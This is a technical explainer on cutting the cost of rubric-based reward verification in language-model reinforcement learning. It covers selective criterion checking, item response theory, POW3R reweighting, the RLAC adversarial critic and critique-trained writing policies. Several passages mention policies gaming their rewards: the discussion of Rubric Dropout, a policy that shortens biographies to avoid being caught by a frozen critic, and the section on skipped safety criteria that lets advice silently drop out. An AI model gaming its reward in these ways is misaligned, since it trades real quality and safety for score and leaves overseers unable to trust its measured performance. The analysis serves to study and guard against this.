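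Making each check cheaper does not add criteria that the rubric lacks. The Baichuan team found that once their policy met most of the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, which increased the risk of false claims. Checking the same rubric more cheaply would not have caught those claims. The team had to add a separate reward for factual accuracy, which required its own searches and added to the cost.

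## Checking only the criteria that separate the samples

A developer can also reduce the cost through selective verification, in which a rule or a model chooses only some of a rubric's criteria to check on each sample. An exact weighted average needs every verdict, but GRPO uses only the differences in reward between samples of the same prompt, and many criteria contribute nothing to those differences.

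### Why unanimous verdicts cancel

Let W be the total weight of the rubric, and let pⱼ be the share of the group's samples that meet criterion j. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, subtracts the group's mean reward from a sample's reward and regroups the result by criterion:

R − mean reward = (w₁(v₁ − p₁) + w₂(v₂ − p₂) + … + wₖ(vₖ − pₖ)) / W

If every sample meets a criterion, v and p are both 1. If every sample fails it, both are 0. Either way the term is zero. These are the terms w(v − p) for the Marie Curie example:

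| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prizes | 3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Polonium and radium | 3 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Birth | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| X-ray units | 1 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Under 200 words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10 | +3 | +2 | 0 | −5 |

Removing the length criterion leaves the advantages unchanged because its row is all zeros. W falls from 10 to 9, but this enlarges the standard deviation and the differences from the mean by the same factor (apart from a tiny effect of any constant that an implementation adds to the denominator). The four length checks therefore had no effect on what the policy learned. With an all-or-nothing reward, removing a criterion that every sample fails can change the advantages, because that criterion sets all the rewards to zero.

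All samples for a prompt often get the same verdict on a criterion. *RuACT* (2026) counted 122,768 combinations of prompt and criterion while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Every sample passed in 35.7% of them and every sample failed in 25.2%. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) found unanimous verdicts on 52% to 80% of criteria across three policies and four datasets.

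So more than half of the checks were unnecessary, but the judge had to make them all to find out which ones. A useful selection rule has to predict which criteria some samples will pass and others will fail. How often the samples all agree also depends on the group size. If a policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, eight independent samples all pass in 43% of groups, and sixteen all pass in 19%.

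### Choosing criteria at random

Random selection needs no prediction. Suppose a rubric has K equally weighted criteria, a sample meets a share s of them, and the judge checks m chosen at random. Every criterion is equally likely to be among the m, so the share met among the checked criteria equals s on average. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is

variance = s(1 − s)/m × (K − m)/(K − 1)

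The second factor appears because the judge never checks the same criterion twice, and it reaches zero when m = K. For a sample that meets 14 of 20 criteria, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.18 with five checks and 0.11 with ten. That is a lot of noise, given that the generative judge's rewards in the probe experiment described earlier varied by only about 0.10 within a group by the end of training.

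Using the same subset for every sample of a prompt removes much of this noise from the comparison. Suppose sample A meets 14 of the 20 criteria, and sample B meets 12 of those 14. If each sample is checked on its own random subset of five criteria, B scores higher than A 22% of the time, because B may draw easier criteria. If both are checked on the same five, B never scores higher. They tie 55% of the time, when the subset includes neither of the two criteria on which they differ, and A scores higher the other 45%.

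*Rubric Dropout* (2026) draws one random subset of criteria per group for this reason. However, it is meant to reduce reward hacking, and its judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so it doesn't reduce the number of criteria checked.

A shared subset doesn't make the advantages themselves unbiased, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that also depends on the subset. Some criteria may also never be checked. If training uses each prompt twice and the judge checks half the criteria each time, a quarter of the prompt's criteria never affect the reward.

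### Choosing criteria by expected information

Yazdani and colleagues choose criteria with item response theory, a method from educational testing that relates a person's chance of answering a question to the person's ability and the question's properties. Computerised adaptive tests use such models to select questions that reveal the most about each test-taker. *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (2024), for example, values each possible question by its Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer would locate the person's ability. Yazdani and colleagues treat each sample as a test-taker and each criterion as a question:

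1. A small network reads the prompt and the text of each criterion and predicts two numbers. The difficulty b is the quality at which a sample has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a determines how sharply that chance rises with quality.
2. A sample of quality z meets the criterion with probability P = Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. The training code finds the quality z that best explains each sample's verdicts so far. It maximises the log-probability of those verdicts minus z²/2, which discourages extreme estimates.
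4. It then calculates the Fisher information that each unjudged criterion would provide about each sample. With φ as the normal bell curve,

   I = a² × φ(a(z − b))² / (P(1 − P))

5. It adds up I over all samples in the group and sends the criterion with the highest total to the judge, which checks it on every sample. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. The final quality estimates are the GRPO rewards.

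The information peaks where P = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the verdict becomes predictable. Doubling a criterion's discrimination, a, quadruples the peak. For example, with three samples of estimated quality −1, 0 and 1 and two unjudged criteria with a = 1, a criterion of difficulty 0 gives total information of 1.51 across the samples, while a very easy one of difficulty −3 gives 0.15. The judge therefore checks the criterion of difficulty 0.

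This method also changes the reward. The quality estimates don't use the rubric's weights, so a criterion worth ten points counts no more than one worth a single point unless it discriminates better. Unanimous verdicts also no longer cancel exactly, because they can shift the samples' estimates by different amounts.

There is only weak evidence that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, as the model assumes. Across samples of the same prompt, the verdicts on two criteria had an average correlation of only 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the dataset. Yazdani and colleagues also used the model to predict a sample's verdict on one criterion from its verdicts on the others. Given one sample that met the criterion and one that didn't, the model ranked the one that met it higher 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well. The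 method's predictive skill seems to come more from estimating how hard each criterion is than how good each sample is.

### Training with half the verdicts

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, with 32 prompts per update and eight samples per prompt. GPT-5.5 checked one criterion per call. The four datasets were medical prompts from RubricHub, science prompts from RubricHub, science prompts from Gunjal and colleagues, and a smaller set with human-written rubrics.

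Before training on partial verdicts, the team tested how many checks they could skip while keeping a correlation of 0.95 between the resulting advantages and those from full judging. On samples from trained policies, random selection could skip 10.0% of criteria, a single ranking made before any verdicts could skip 19.3%, and adaptive selection could skip 21.0%. On samples from untrained policies, the single ranking did slightly better than adaptive selection (19.6% against 18.5%). All of these percentages are far below the share of unanimous criteria, so the selection rules found only some of the unnecessary checks.

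The team then trained policies using verdicts on only some of the criteria. The score is the weighted share of criteria met on test prompts, averaged over the four datasets.

| Reward | Selection | Criteria judged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | n/a | n/a | 70.0% |
| Weighted average | All | 100% | 73.8% |
| Weighted average | Random | 50% | 71.4% |
| Item response | All | 100% | 75.2% |
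| Item response | Adaptive | 80% | 74.9% |
| Item response | Adaptive | 50% | 73.9% |
| Item response | Random | 50% | 73.2% |

In the main comparison, adaptive selection with half the verdicts matches ordinary GRPO with all of them (73.9% against 73.8%), but the two policies were trained with different rewards, which explains most of the match. When every criterion is judged, the policy trained with the item response reward scores 1.4 points higher than the one trained with the weighted average. Halving the verdicts lowers the item response policy's score by 1.3 points with adaptive selection and by 2.0 with random selection. Adaptive selection therefore gains 0.7 points over random selection, based on one training run per setting. No run combined the weighted-average reward with adaptively chosen criteria, which would have isolated the effect of selection.

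The match may not hold for other policies. With full judging, Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well with either reward, so they would have no gain to offset the loss from checking fewer criteria.

Selection reduced the judge's work. On medical prompts, calls per update fell from 7,685 to 3,916. Median judging time fell from 1,457 to 735 seconds, and the time for the whole update fell 23.5%, from 2,336 to 1,787 seconds. Science updates took 28.7% less time.

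These time savings depend on how many calls can run at once, which was only eight here. An adaptive rule must wait for each criterion's verdicts before choosing the next one. Checking half of a 30-criterion rubric therefore takes 15 rounds, while a developer with enough capacity could check all 30 criteria at once and finish sooner. Ranking the criteria once in advance avoids the wait and loses little accuracy. The savings also shrink if the judge reads the whole rubric in one call. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, cutting the rubric from 26 criteria to 13 reduces the tokens by about a third.

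### Reweighting the criteria that split the group

POW3R, the method in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), keeps every criterion but gives more weight to those on which the samples' verdicts differ. The researchers had found that the weights chosen by human writers hardly correlated with how much the verdicts varied, and that 45–51% of the weight went to criteria on which all the samples got the same verdict.

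POW3R sorts the criteria into categories, such as completeness and truthfulness, and gives each category an equal share of the reward. Within a category, each criterion's human weight has a multiplier that starts at 1. After each pass through the prompts, the multiplier changes as follows:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts across the samples, and divide it by the weighted average for the category.
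2. Average the result with 1, and limit it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
3. Move the multiplier a fifth of the way to this target.

If a category has two equally weighted criteria, one met by half the samples and the other by all of them, their targets are about 1.48 and 0.67, respectively. The second criterion's share of the category's weight would eventually fall from 50% to 31%.

Lowering the weight of a unanimous criterion has no effect by itself, for the same reason that removing it has none. It matters in POW3R because each category's total weight is fixed, so the category's other criteria gain the weight and count for more relative to criteria in other categories. Tyagi and colleagues also report that the spread of rewards within a group increases by 25–37%, but GRPO divides by the spread, so this alone doesn't strengthen the update.

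On the hard subset of HealthBench, averaged over three runs, Qwen3-4B scored 29.6% with fixed weights, 30.5% with equal categories and 32.7% with POW3R. Qwen3-8B scored 29.9%, 30.7% and 31.5%, respectively. Other teams found smaller gains. POW3R beat fixed weights by 0.9 points in Yazdani and colleagues' comparison, and a reweighting method modelled on it gained 0.2 to 0.8 points in *RuACT*.

Reweighting saves no checks in any one update, because the judge has to assess every criterion on every sample to calculate the multipliers, but it could save checks by shortening training. On prompts with images, one policy first reached a validation score of 48% at update 166 with POW3R and at update 581 with fixed weights. A run that stopped at that score would need far fewer checks in total with POW3R, although the 3.5-fold difference in updates is approximate because validation ran only every 83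 updates.

### A safety criterion that every sample passes

Suppose a rubric for chest pain requires the answer to tell the patient to call an ambulance, and all of the policy's samples currently do so. The criterion cancels out, so a selection rule based on information will skip it. If the policy later starts omitting the advice, the reward won't change. The cancellation argument can't justify this risk, because we only know that a check was unnecessary after seeing that its verdicts were unanimous, and the next verdicts may not be.

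*DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, uses a fixed list of 21 criteria, including one that the agent use only the tools it is allowed to use. The untrained policy failed this criterion in 2.8% of 720 attempts, the lowest failure rate on the list. During training, DRACO drops from the reward any criterion that passes for almost every group. But if failures are independent, one in five groups of eight attempts contains a violation. If the attempts tie on everything else, the violating attempt has an advantage of −2.65, a strong correction that is lost if the criterion is dropped.

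Fisher information has the same weakness. When a sample has a 99% chance of meeting a criterion with a = 1, the expected information is 0.07, compared with 0.64 at even odds. Yet a failure would pull the quality estimate 99 times as hard as a pass. The judge therefore rarely checks for surprising failures under this selection rule, even though the reward is very sensitive to them. The formula also measures only what a verdict reveals about quality, not how much harm a failure would do.

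A skipped criterion can also stay skipped, because without new verdicts its recorded pass rate stays high. Meanwhile, the policy still earns rewards for other content, which may crowd out the unrewarded advice. This would be hard to see in average scores. If the pass rate of one criterion in a 30-item rubric fell from 100% to 90%, the average would drop by a third of a point, less than most of the differences in the table above.

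If the judge skips criteria that every sample fails, it could miss the first success. In *RuACT*, a policy trained with ordinary GRPO and full judging met 35% of initially failed criteria in at least one of eight samples by update 200. Permanently skipping those criteria would have left that progress unrewarded.

### Keeping watch on skipped criteria

The safest remedy is for a developer to list the few criteria whose failure would be serious and have the judge check them on every sample. This adds few checks if the list is short, but it only protects against failures that someone considered serious in advance. POW3R keeps the multiplier for every criterion at or above 0.67, so a new failure on any of them affects the reward immediately, but the judge must check every criterion on every sample.

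Random audits require less judging. Suppose the judge normally skips a criterion but checks it on all samples in a random 5% of groups. If the criterion applies to all 32 prompts in an update, with eight samples each, and the failure rate rises to 1%, the audits will take about nine updates on average to find a failure. If the judge skips half the rubric, auditing that half at the 5% rate adds only 2.5% of the work of full judging.

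Audits work poorly for criteria written for a single prompt. In two passes through the data, a 5% audit has only a 10% chance of checking such a criterion. A developer would have to pool similar criteria, such as all those about urgent referral, and treat a failure on one as a reason to check the others.

An audit can be used to correct the reward or to detect failures. Multiplying an audited criterion's weight by 20 would keep the weighted sum right on average, but the rare audited groups would then produce very noisy updates. It seems better to use the normal weight and return the criterion to regular checking after a failure. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) has a similar rule for agents, which lets dormant criteria become active again when the failures they describe reappear. That rule requires a way to notice those failures, which audits provide.

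*RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that all samples satisfy, and *EvoRubric* (2026) removes them. Both raise the same concern if nobody checks the original requirement again. Another option is a trained critic that reads the reply before choosing a criterion. It might notice that the reply omits the ambulance, which pass rates and earlier verdicts can't reveal.

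## Training a critic to choose what to check

A team from UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Shanghai Jiao Tong University introduced *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), which trains the policy together with a critic. The critic reads each sample and proposes the criterion the sample seems most likely to fail. The critic earns a reward for naming a real fault, and the policy earns one when the critic fails to do so.

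### From every criterion to the weakest one

RLAC starts from the strict aim behind the all-or-nothing reward, which is the product of the verdicts on every criterion. Let R(a, c) be the verdict on criterion c for sample a. The method turns the aim of maximising this product into a contest between two models in three steps:

1. The product equals the minimum of R(a, c) over all criteria.
2. Finding the minimum by search still means checking the whole list, which is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program. RLAC replaces the search with a critic, a language model that reads the prompt and the sample and writes down one criterion.
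3. The policy tries to make the expected verdict on that criterion as high as possible, and the critic tries to make it as low as possible:

   maximum over policies of the minimum over critics of the expected R(a, c)

Failing a response for any single fault removes the need to weight criteria or combine verdicts, but it also means that one wrong date lowers a biography's score as much as an invented career does. The approach suits tasks where any fault is serious. Estimating a weighted average requires verdicts that represent the whole rubric, which the earlier selection methods try to provide. A critic that looks only for failures would bias that estimate.

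### A critic that misses faults

According to *RLAC*, the contest has the same solution as the original aim. That is only guaranteed if the critic finds a failure whenever one exists. Let p be the share of samples without any fault, and let d be the share of faulty samples in which the critic names a real fault. Then

expected measured reward = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

If a fraction p of samples are faultless and the critic catches a fraction d of the others, the average measured reward exceeds its true value, p, by (1 − p)(1 − d). For example, if 20% of samples are faultless and the critic catches 40% of the others, the measured reward is 0.68 instead of 0.20.

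Like random verifier errors, this inflation does little harm if the critic catches all faulty samples equally often. Uneven detection is harmful because the policy can raise its reward by replacing faults the critic catches with faults it misses. Training the critic is supposed to teach it to catch those missed faults as the policy shifts toward them.

The natural baseline for a critic is checking one fact at random. If one of a biography's 28 facts is false, a random check finds it 3.6% of the time, and otherwise the biography passes. A critic that can recognise doubtful claims should do far better. Random checks work much better when errors are common. The untrained Qwen3-8B model stated about 34 facts per eight-sentence biography, of which 12 were false, so a random check would have found an error 35% of the time. A critic should therefore help more late in training, when few errors remain.

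### One training step

For biographies, a training step works as follows.

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person, say Marie Curie.
2. The critic reads each biography and looks for the sentence with the clearest factual error. It writes a reason, the number of the sentence and the wrong claim in at most eight words. It might pick out the claim that she won the chemistry prize in 1910. The proposed criterion is that this claim is correct.
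3. The verifier first tests whether the numbered sentence really makes the claim. Without this test, the critic could earn rewards by inventing errors. FActScore's fact checker then compares the claim with Wikipedia. Curie won the prize in 1911, so the biography fails.
4. The policy learns to prefer biographies that passed over biographies of the same person that failed.
5. The critic learns to prefer proposals that exposed a real error over proposals about the same biography that named a true claim or one that wasn't there.

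Steps 4 and 5 use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, explain it as a shortcut. The longer route is to fit a reward model to the pairs and then train a policy to maximise its score, minus a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Under that assumption, minimising a single loss on the pairs leads to the same policy:

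loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻))])

Here a⁺ is the preferred output and a⁻ is the other, π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the reference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A larger β holds the model closer to the reference. Before the first update, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a⁺ and halves that of a⁻, the bracketed term becomes 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. RLAC could use GRPO instead, but the team chose DPO because it is simple and stable and can learn from yes-or-no verdicts.

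The derivation uses one criterion per sample, whereas the experiments use four for biographies and two for programs. A sample counts as preferred only if it passes all of them. Adding criteria exposes more faults but leaves fewer samples that pass, and DPO needs at least one sample that passes and one that fails. Suppose each criterion exposes a fault with probability 0.4, independently of the others. With four criteria, 13% of samples pass, and about 75% of groups of ten contain at least one that does. With eight, fewer than 2% of samples pass, and only 16% of groups contain a passing sample.

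The derivation requires a critic that never misses a fault, but early training works because the critic misses some. The untrained policy makes about twelve errors per biography, so a perfect critic would reject nearly every sample and leave DPO with no pairs. With an imperfect critic, a biography with fewer errors is more likely to pass, which gives the policy a rough form of partial credit that the strict objective doesn't include.

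### Biographies with a sixth of the checks

The team took 170 people from a Wikipedia dataset, 120 for training and 50 for testing, and asked for biographies of four or eight sentences. They compared RLAC with two established methods. FactTune-FS, from Tian and colleagues, verifies exhaustively, using FActScore to check every fact in every sample. It then pairs the samples, prefers the one in each pair with the larger share of supported facts, and trains on these preferences with DPO. The other method uses ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model that scores a biography without looking anything up.

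These are the results for Qwen3-8B with eight sentences:

| Method | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | n/a |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | n/a |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC made 5.7 times fewer verifier calls than FactTune-FS on eight-sentence biographies, which contain about 30 facts each. Each RLAC round took 120 × 10 × 4 = 4,800 calls, so its total of 76,800 corresponds to 16 rounds. Checking every fact takes around 36,000 calls per round, so FactTune-FS's total corresponds to about 12 rounds. RLAC therefore made about 7.5 times fewer calls per round but ran more rounds. On four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 facts, it made 4.4 times fewer calls. The reduction per round is the number of facts divided by the number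 of proposals, so it should continue to grow with longer answers if four proposals remain enough.

RLAC's lead in accuracy is less certain than its reduction in calls. It had the highest score for both model sizes and both lengths, but the gap in the table is only 0.022. When the team ran the eight-sentence experiment three times with Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.017. A gap of 0.022 between two single runs could be chance, although the consistent ordering makes that less likely. RLAC's scores were also taken after 8, 10, 12 or 16 rounds, depending on the setting, and the paper describes no separate validation set for choosing when to stop. RLAC averaged about 71,000 calls and FactTune-FS about 403,000, a difference much larger than the variation between runs.

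On a second set of topics, 170 common medical conditions, RLAC scored 0.955 with 76,800 calls, and FactTune-FS scored 0.945 with 524,329. The untrained Qwen3-4B model already scored 0.909 there, so there was less room for improvement. Together, these experiments suggest that a trained critic can at least match exhaustive checking on factual precision with far fewer calls.

The team points out that exhaustive checking can count the same statement several times, which may explain how a method with less information could do better. For example, one sentence describes Aaron Kwok as a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor with versatile talent in music and film. A plausible decomposition yields seven facts, six of them overlapping versions of the same claim, such as that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer. If that claim were wrong, it would lower the score six times.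 This is a flaw in the baseline, but merging duplicates would fix it without a critic and would also reduce the number of calls. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that merges duplicates, or one that checks four facts chosen at random.

The comparison with ArmoRM is the least informative. In the four-sentence setting, ArmoRM lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.696 to 0.654. A general-purpose reward model without access to Wikipedia is evidently a poor fact checker, but a reward model trained on FActScore's verdicts might have done better.

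### The critic's share of the work

A count of verifier calls leaves out the compute the critic uses. In the biography experiments, the critic starts as a copy of the policy's base model, so it is just as large. It has to be trained, and it has to read each biography and write a reason for every proposal. FactTune-FS needs no critic, though it does need a model to split each biography into facts.

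Each of RLAC's 76,800 proposals takes three operations: running the critic, checking that the claim is in the text, and comparing it with Wikipedia. That makes about 230,000 operations, while FactTune-FS needs about 439,000 comparisons and perhaps 15,000 extractions. If every operation used the same amount of compute, the saving would fall from 5.7-fold to roughly twofold, before counting the compute used to train the critic. The actual ratio depends on the hardware and the size of each model, and *RLAC* doesn't report total compute.

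The headline figure probably overstates the saving for biographies checked against a stored copy of Wikipedia. It is more accurate when each check requires a paid web search or hours of GPU time, because the critic adds little work by comparison. In machine-learning research, for example, testing an idea can require training a model. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains critics to predict which research ideas are promising and compares a policy trained by verifying every idea with one trained using a critic.

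### Programs: where the 97.5% saving comes from

For programs, RLAC's critic proposes a test input that it predicts the program will handle wrongly. The comparison is with *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o-mini to write about 20 tests for each of 124,000 programming problems. It then removed every test that a stronger coding model's solution failed, and every problem left with fewer than five tests, leaving 87,149 problems with an average of 15.87 tests each. The rule-based method, AceCoder-Rule, rewards a program only if it passes all the tests for its problem. A second method, AceCoder-RM, uses a reward model trained on about 300,000 pairs of better and worse programs.

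AceCoder-Rule and AceCoder-RM train on the hardest quarter of the problems, about 22,000. RLAC used 2,000 problems drawn at random from the same quarter. All the methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter coding models. The scores are averages over nine results from HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench:

| Method | From the base model | From the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
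| Untrained policy | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCoder-RM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

*RLAC* reports about 7.86 million test runs for AceCoder-Rule and 192,000 for RLAC, a reduction of 97.5%, or 41-fold. Most of this has nothing to do with how the critic chooses tests:

| | AceCoder-Rule | RLAC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 22,000 | 2,000 | 11 |
| Test runs per problem | 357 | 96 | 3.7 |
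| Total test runs | 7.86 million | 192,000 | 41 |

Training on fewer problems doesn't require a critic. The model may learn more from each problem with the critic's tests, so that 2,000 problems are enough, but showing this would require training AceCoder-Rule on the same 2,000 problems, which the team didn't do.

Even the factor of 3.7 may be too high. Zeng and colleagues describe a single pass through the data with eight programs per problem. At 15.87 tests per program, that makes 127 test runs per problem and about 2.8 million in total, well below 7.86 million. On those figures, RLAC used only about a quarter fewer tests per problem. RLAC also has to run each test twice, once on the policy's program and once on a reference program that supplies the expected output.

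Here too, RLAC replaces test runs with text generation, which takes more compute. Its 96 tests per problem imply six rounds, in which the policy wrote 96,000 programs and the critic wrote 192,000 proposals, each with some reasoning. AceCoder-Rule needed about 176,000 programs for one pass and no critic. The team acknowledges that unit tests take little compute and gives the test counts only for completeness. Their main argument is that a critic that invents new tests can find bugs a fixed list misses.

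In one of the paper's examples, a function should resize a drawing canvas and fill the new area with empty pixels, but the policy's version also erases the existing drawing. Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which can't reveal the bug. After training, it proposed a test that does reveal it, enlarging a canvas that was already filled in.

The benchmark scores give this argument modest support. RLAC led AceCoder-Rule by 0.9 and 0.7 points, with one run per setting. The instruction-tuned policy's lead on HumanEval, 93.3% to 90.9%, amounts to four of the 164 problems. RLAC scored about a point lower on the full version of BigCodeBench with plain-instruction tasks.

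### Random verdicts and a frozen critic

To find out which parts of RLAC matter, the team changed them one at a time in the biography task:

| Version | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

When random labels replaced the verifier's verdicts, the policy scored 0.012 lower after training than before, a drop small enough to be noise. The full method's gain of about 0.2 disappeared, so that gain depends on real verdicts. The experiment doesn't establish how accurate a verifier has to be, because it tests only the extreme case in which the verdicts carry no information.

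Freezing the critic, so that only the policy learns, gave a slightly higher FActScore than training it. The team calls this result superficial because the policy achieved it by stating fewer facts, about 22 per biography instead of 26. It made one fewer error but also stated almost four fewer correct facts. A reader would probably prefer the longer biography, but RLAC's objective only requires that no claim be false, and by that standard the policy with the frozen critic did better. Neither version rewards coverage, and the policy is kept from saying very little mainly by the fixed number of sentences. With a trained critic the policy happened to keep its facts, but nothing in the reward ensures that it will on another task.

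The critic's success rate is a clearer reason to train it. The share of the frozen critic's proposals that found a real error quickly fell to about 19%. About 17.5% of the facts in the final biographies from the policy trained with this critic were false, so picking facts at random would have worked about as well. The trained critic still found a real error in about 40% of its proposals at round 16. In RLAC's eight-sentence biographies, between 11% and 18% of the facts were false by the end of training, depending on the model, so the trained critic found errors two to four times as often as random choice would have.

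That advantage is useful, but the critic is still far from the perfect one in the derivation. The final biographies still contained three to five errors on average, so few can have been error-free, yet 60% of the critic's proposals failed to expose one.

The critic also takes time to become useful. Early in training, it flagged minor points or true claims, and the Qwen3-8B policy's FActScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising. In one biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the initial critic flagged the claim that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic flagged the false claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a mosque; the prayer took place in a church hall.

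In the programming task, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had begun to repeat small variations of earlier tests. The resulting policies differed by only two problems on HumanEval, where scores rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one.

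### What the verifier has to know

RLAC shifts the difficulty of grading from listing criteria to verifying them. The verifier must give a reliable verdict on any criterion the critic proposes, including ones nobody foresaw. Both test tasks have such a verifier, which is unusual.

For biographies, the verifier is Wikipedia plus a fact checker. Tian and colleagues note that checking against reference texts works only for subjects that have good ones. They also tested a method that needs no references, which turns each claim into a question, has a language model answer it 20 times, and uses the share of the most common answer as a measure of the model's confidence. Training on this measure worked less well than training on FActScore, the only method they tested that both added correct facts and removed false ones. A model can also be confidently wrong, and a critic trained against its confidence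 would not learn to find those errors.

For coding tasks, the verifier runs a reference program on the input the critic proposes and treats its output as correct. The AceCoder data has no reference solutions, so RLAC uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write them and keeps those that pass the existing tests. But the critic searches for unusual cases that those tests don't cover, which is where the reference is least trustworthy. If the reference mishandles an empty list, a correct program fails and the critic earns a reward for the disagreement. References written by GPT-4o gave almost the same benchmark average, 56.5 compared with 56.6, so the results don't depend on using a model from the same family. This doesn't rule out errors that both sets of references share, and however many tests the critic proposes, correctness is still judged against one model's solution.

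The verifier also determines which faults a critic can report. In the biography task, the critic must quote a claim from the text. It can't object that a biography of Curie leaves out her Nobel Prizes, because the verifier would reject the proposal as absent from the text. The same design applied to medical advice could catch a wrong dose but would miss a failure to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. To reward a critic for noticing omissions, the verifier would have to decide whether the missing advice was needed, a medical judgement that it can't make just by looking up a claim.

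### Critics for tasks without a verifier

Creative writing has no equivalent of Wikipedia or a test run. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train a critic for such tasks by measuring whether its advice helps. Their critic writes a short critique with suggestions for improvement instead of naming one criterion to check. Training alternates between two stages:

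1. The policy writes a first draft, and the critic writes four different critiques of it. The policy revises the draft once for each critique. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision together and gives a score from 1 to 10. The score depends on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. GRPO then trains the critic on these scores.
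2. The updated critic comments on new drafts, and the policy revises them. A judge that can't see the critiques compares each revision with its draft. Where the revision is better, DPO trains the policy to prefer it, so that the policy learns to write the improved version directly.

The judge has to see the whole exchange because advice that looks good can be useless to a particular policy. When Kim and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one, a judge rated the critiques slightly higher, but an 8-billion-parameter policy followed them less closely. For one martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the policy made most of the suggested changes. The larger critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together, and the policy carried out only small parts of the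 redesign.

On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, the Qwen3-8B policy improved as follows:

| Source of the critiques used in training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.33 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for the quality of its critiques alone | 75.18 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for better revisions alone | 75.63 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for the whole exchange | 75.96 |
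| The same, with critic and policy trained in turn for three rounds | 76.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on revisions, since even the untrained critic adds three points. The choice of reward for the critic matters much less. The critiques themselves also help. In a test that didn't train the policy, revising a draft with a critique written for it raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 without a critique and 0.55 with a critique of another draft.

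The last row of the table adds another 0.76 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the critic's adapting to the policy, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The policy in the last row went through three rounds of DPO on fresh drafts, while the others trained on the same number of pairs in one round. Repeated rounds can help by themselves, because the later pairs come from a better policy. A run with three rounds and a frozen critic would have separated the two effects. Human readers also found an improvement, preferring the three-round policy on 36 of 50 prompts and the one-round policy on 5.

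Without a verifier, the method relies entirely on the judge. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the exchanges, and it agreed with the original judge on 77.9% of the pairs that both judges ranked. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but two judges can share a preference for the same superficial qualities. The method also doesn't save any judging, because each critique needs its own revision and score, whereas RLAC was designed to reduce the number of verdicts.

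Other work uses a standard from outside the two models being trained. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge, and rewards both when the judge picks the answer marked as better in the preference data. In *HarnessRL* (2026), one model proposes a change to the rubric and a separate critic must approve it. The critic first regrades the current policy's samples with the new rubric, so a change that made sense for an earlier policy isn't accepted automatically.

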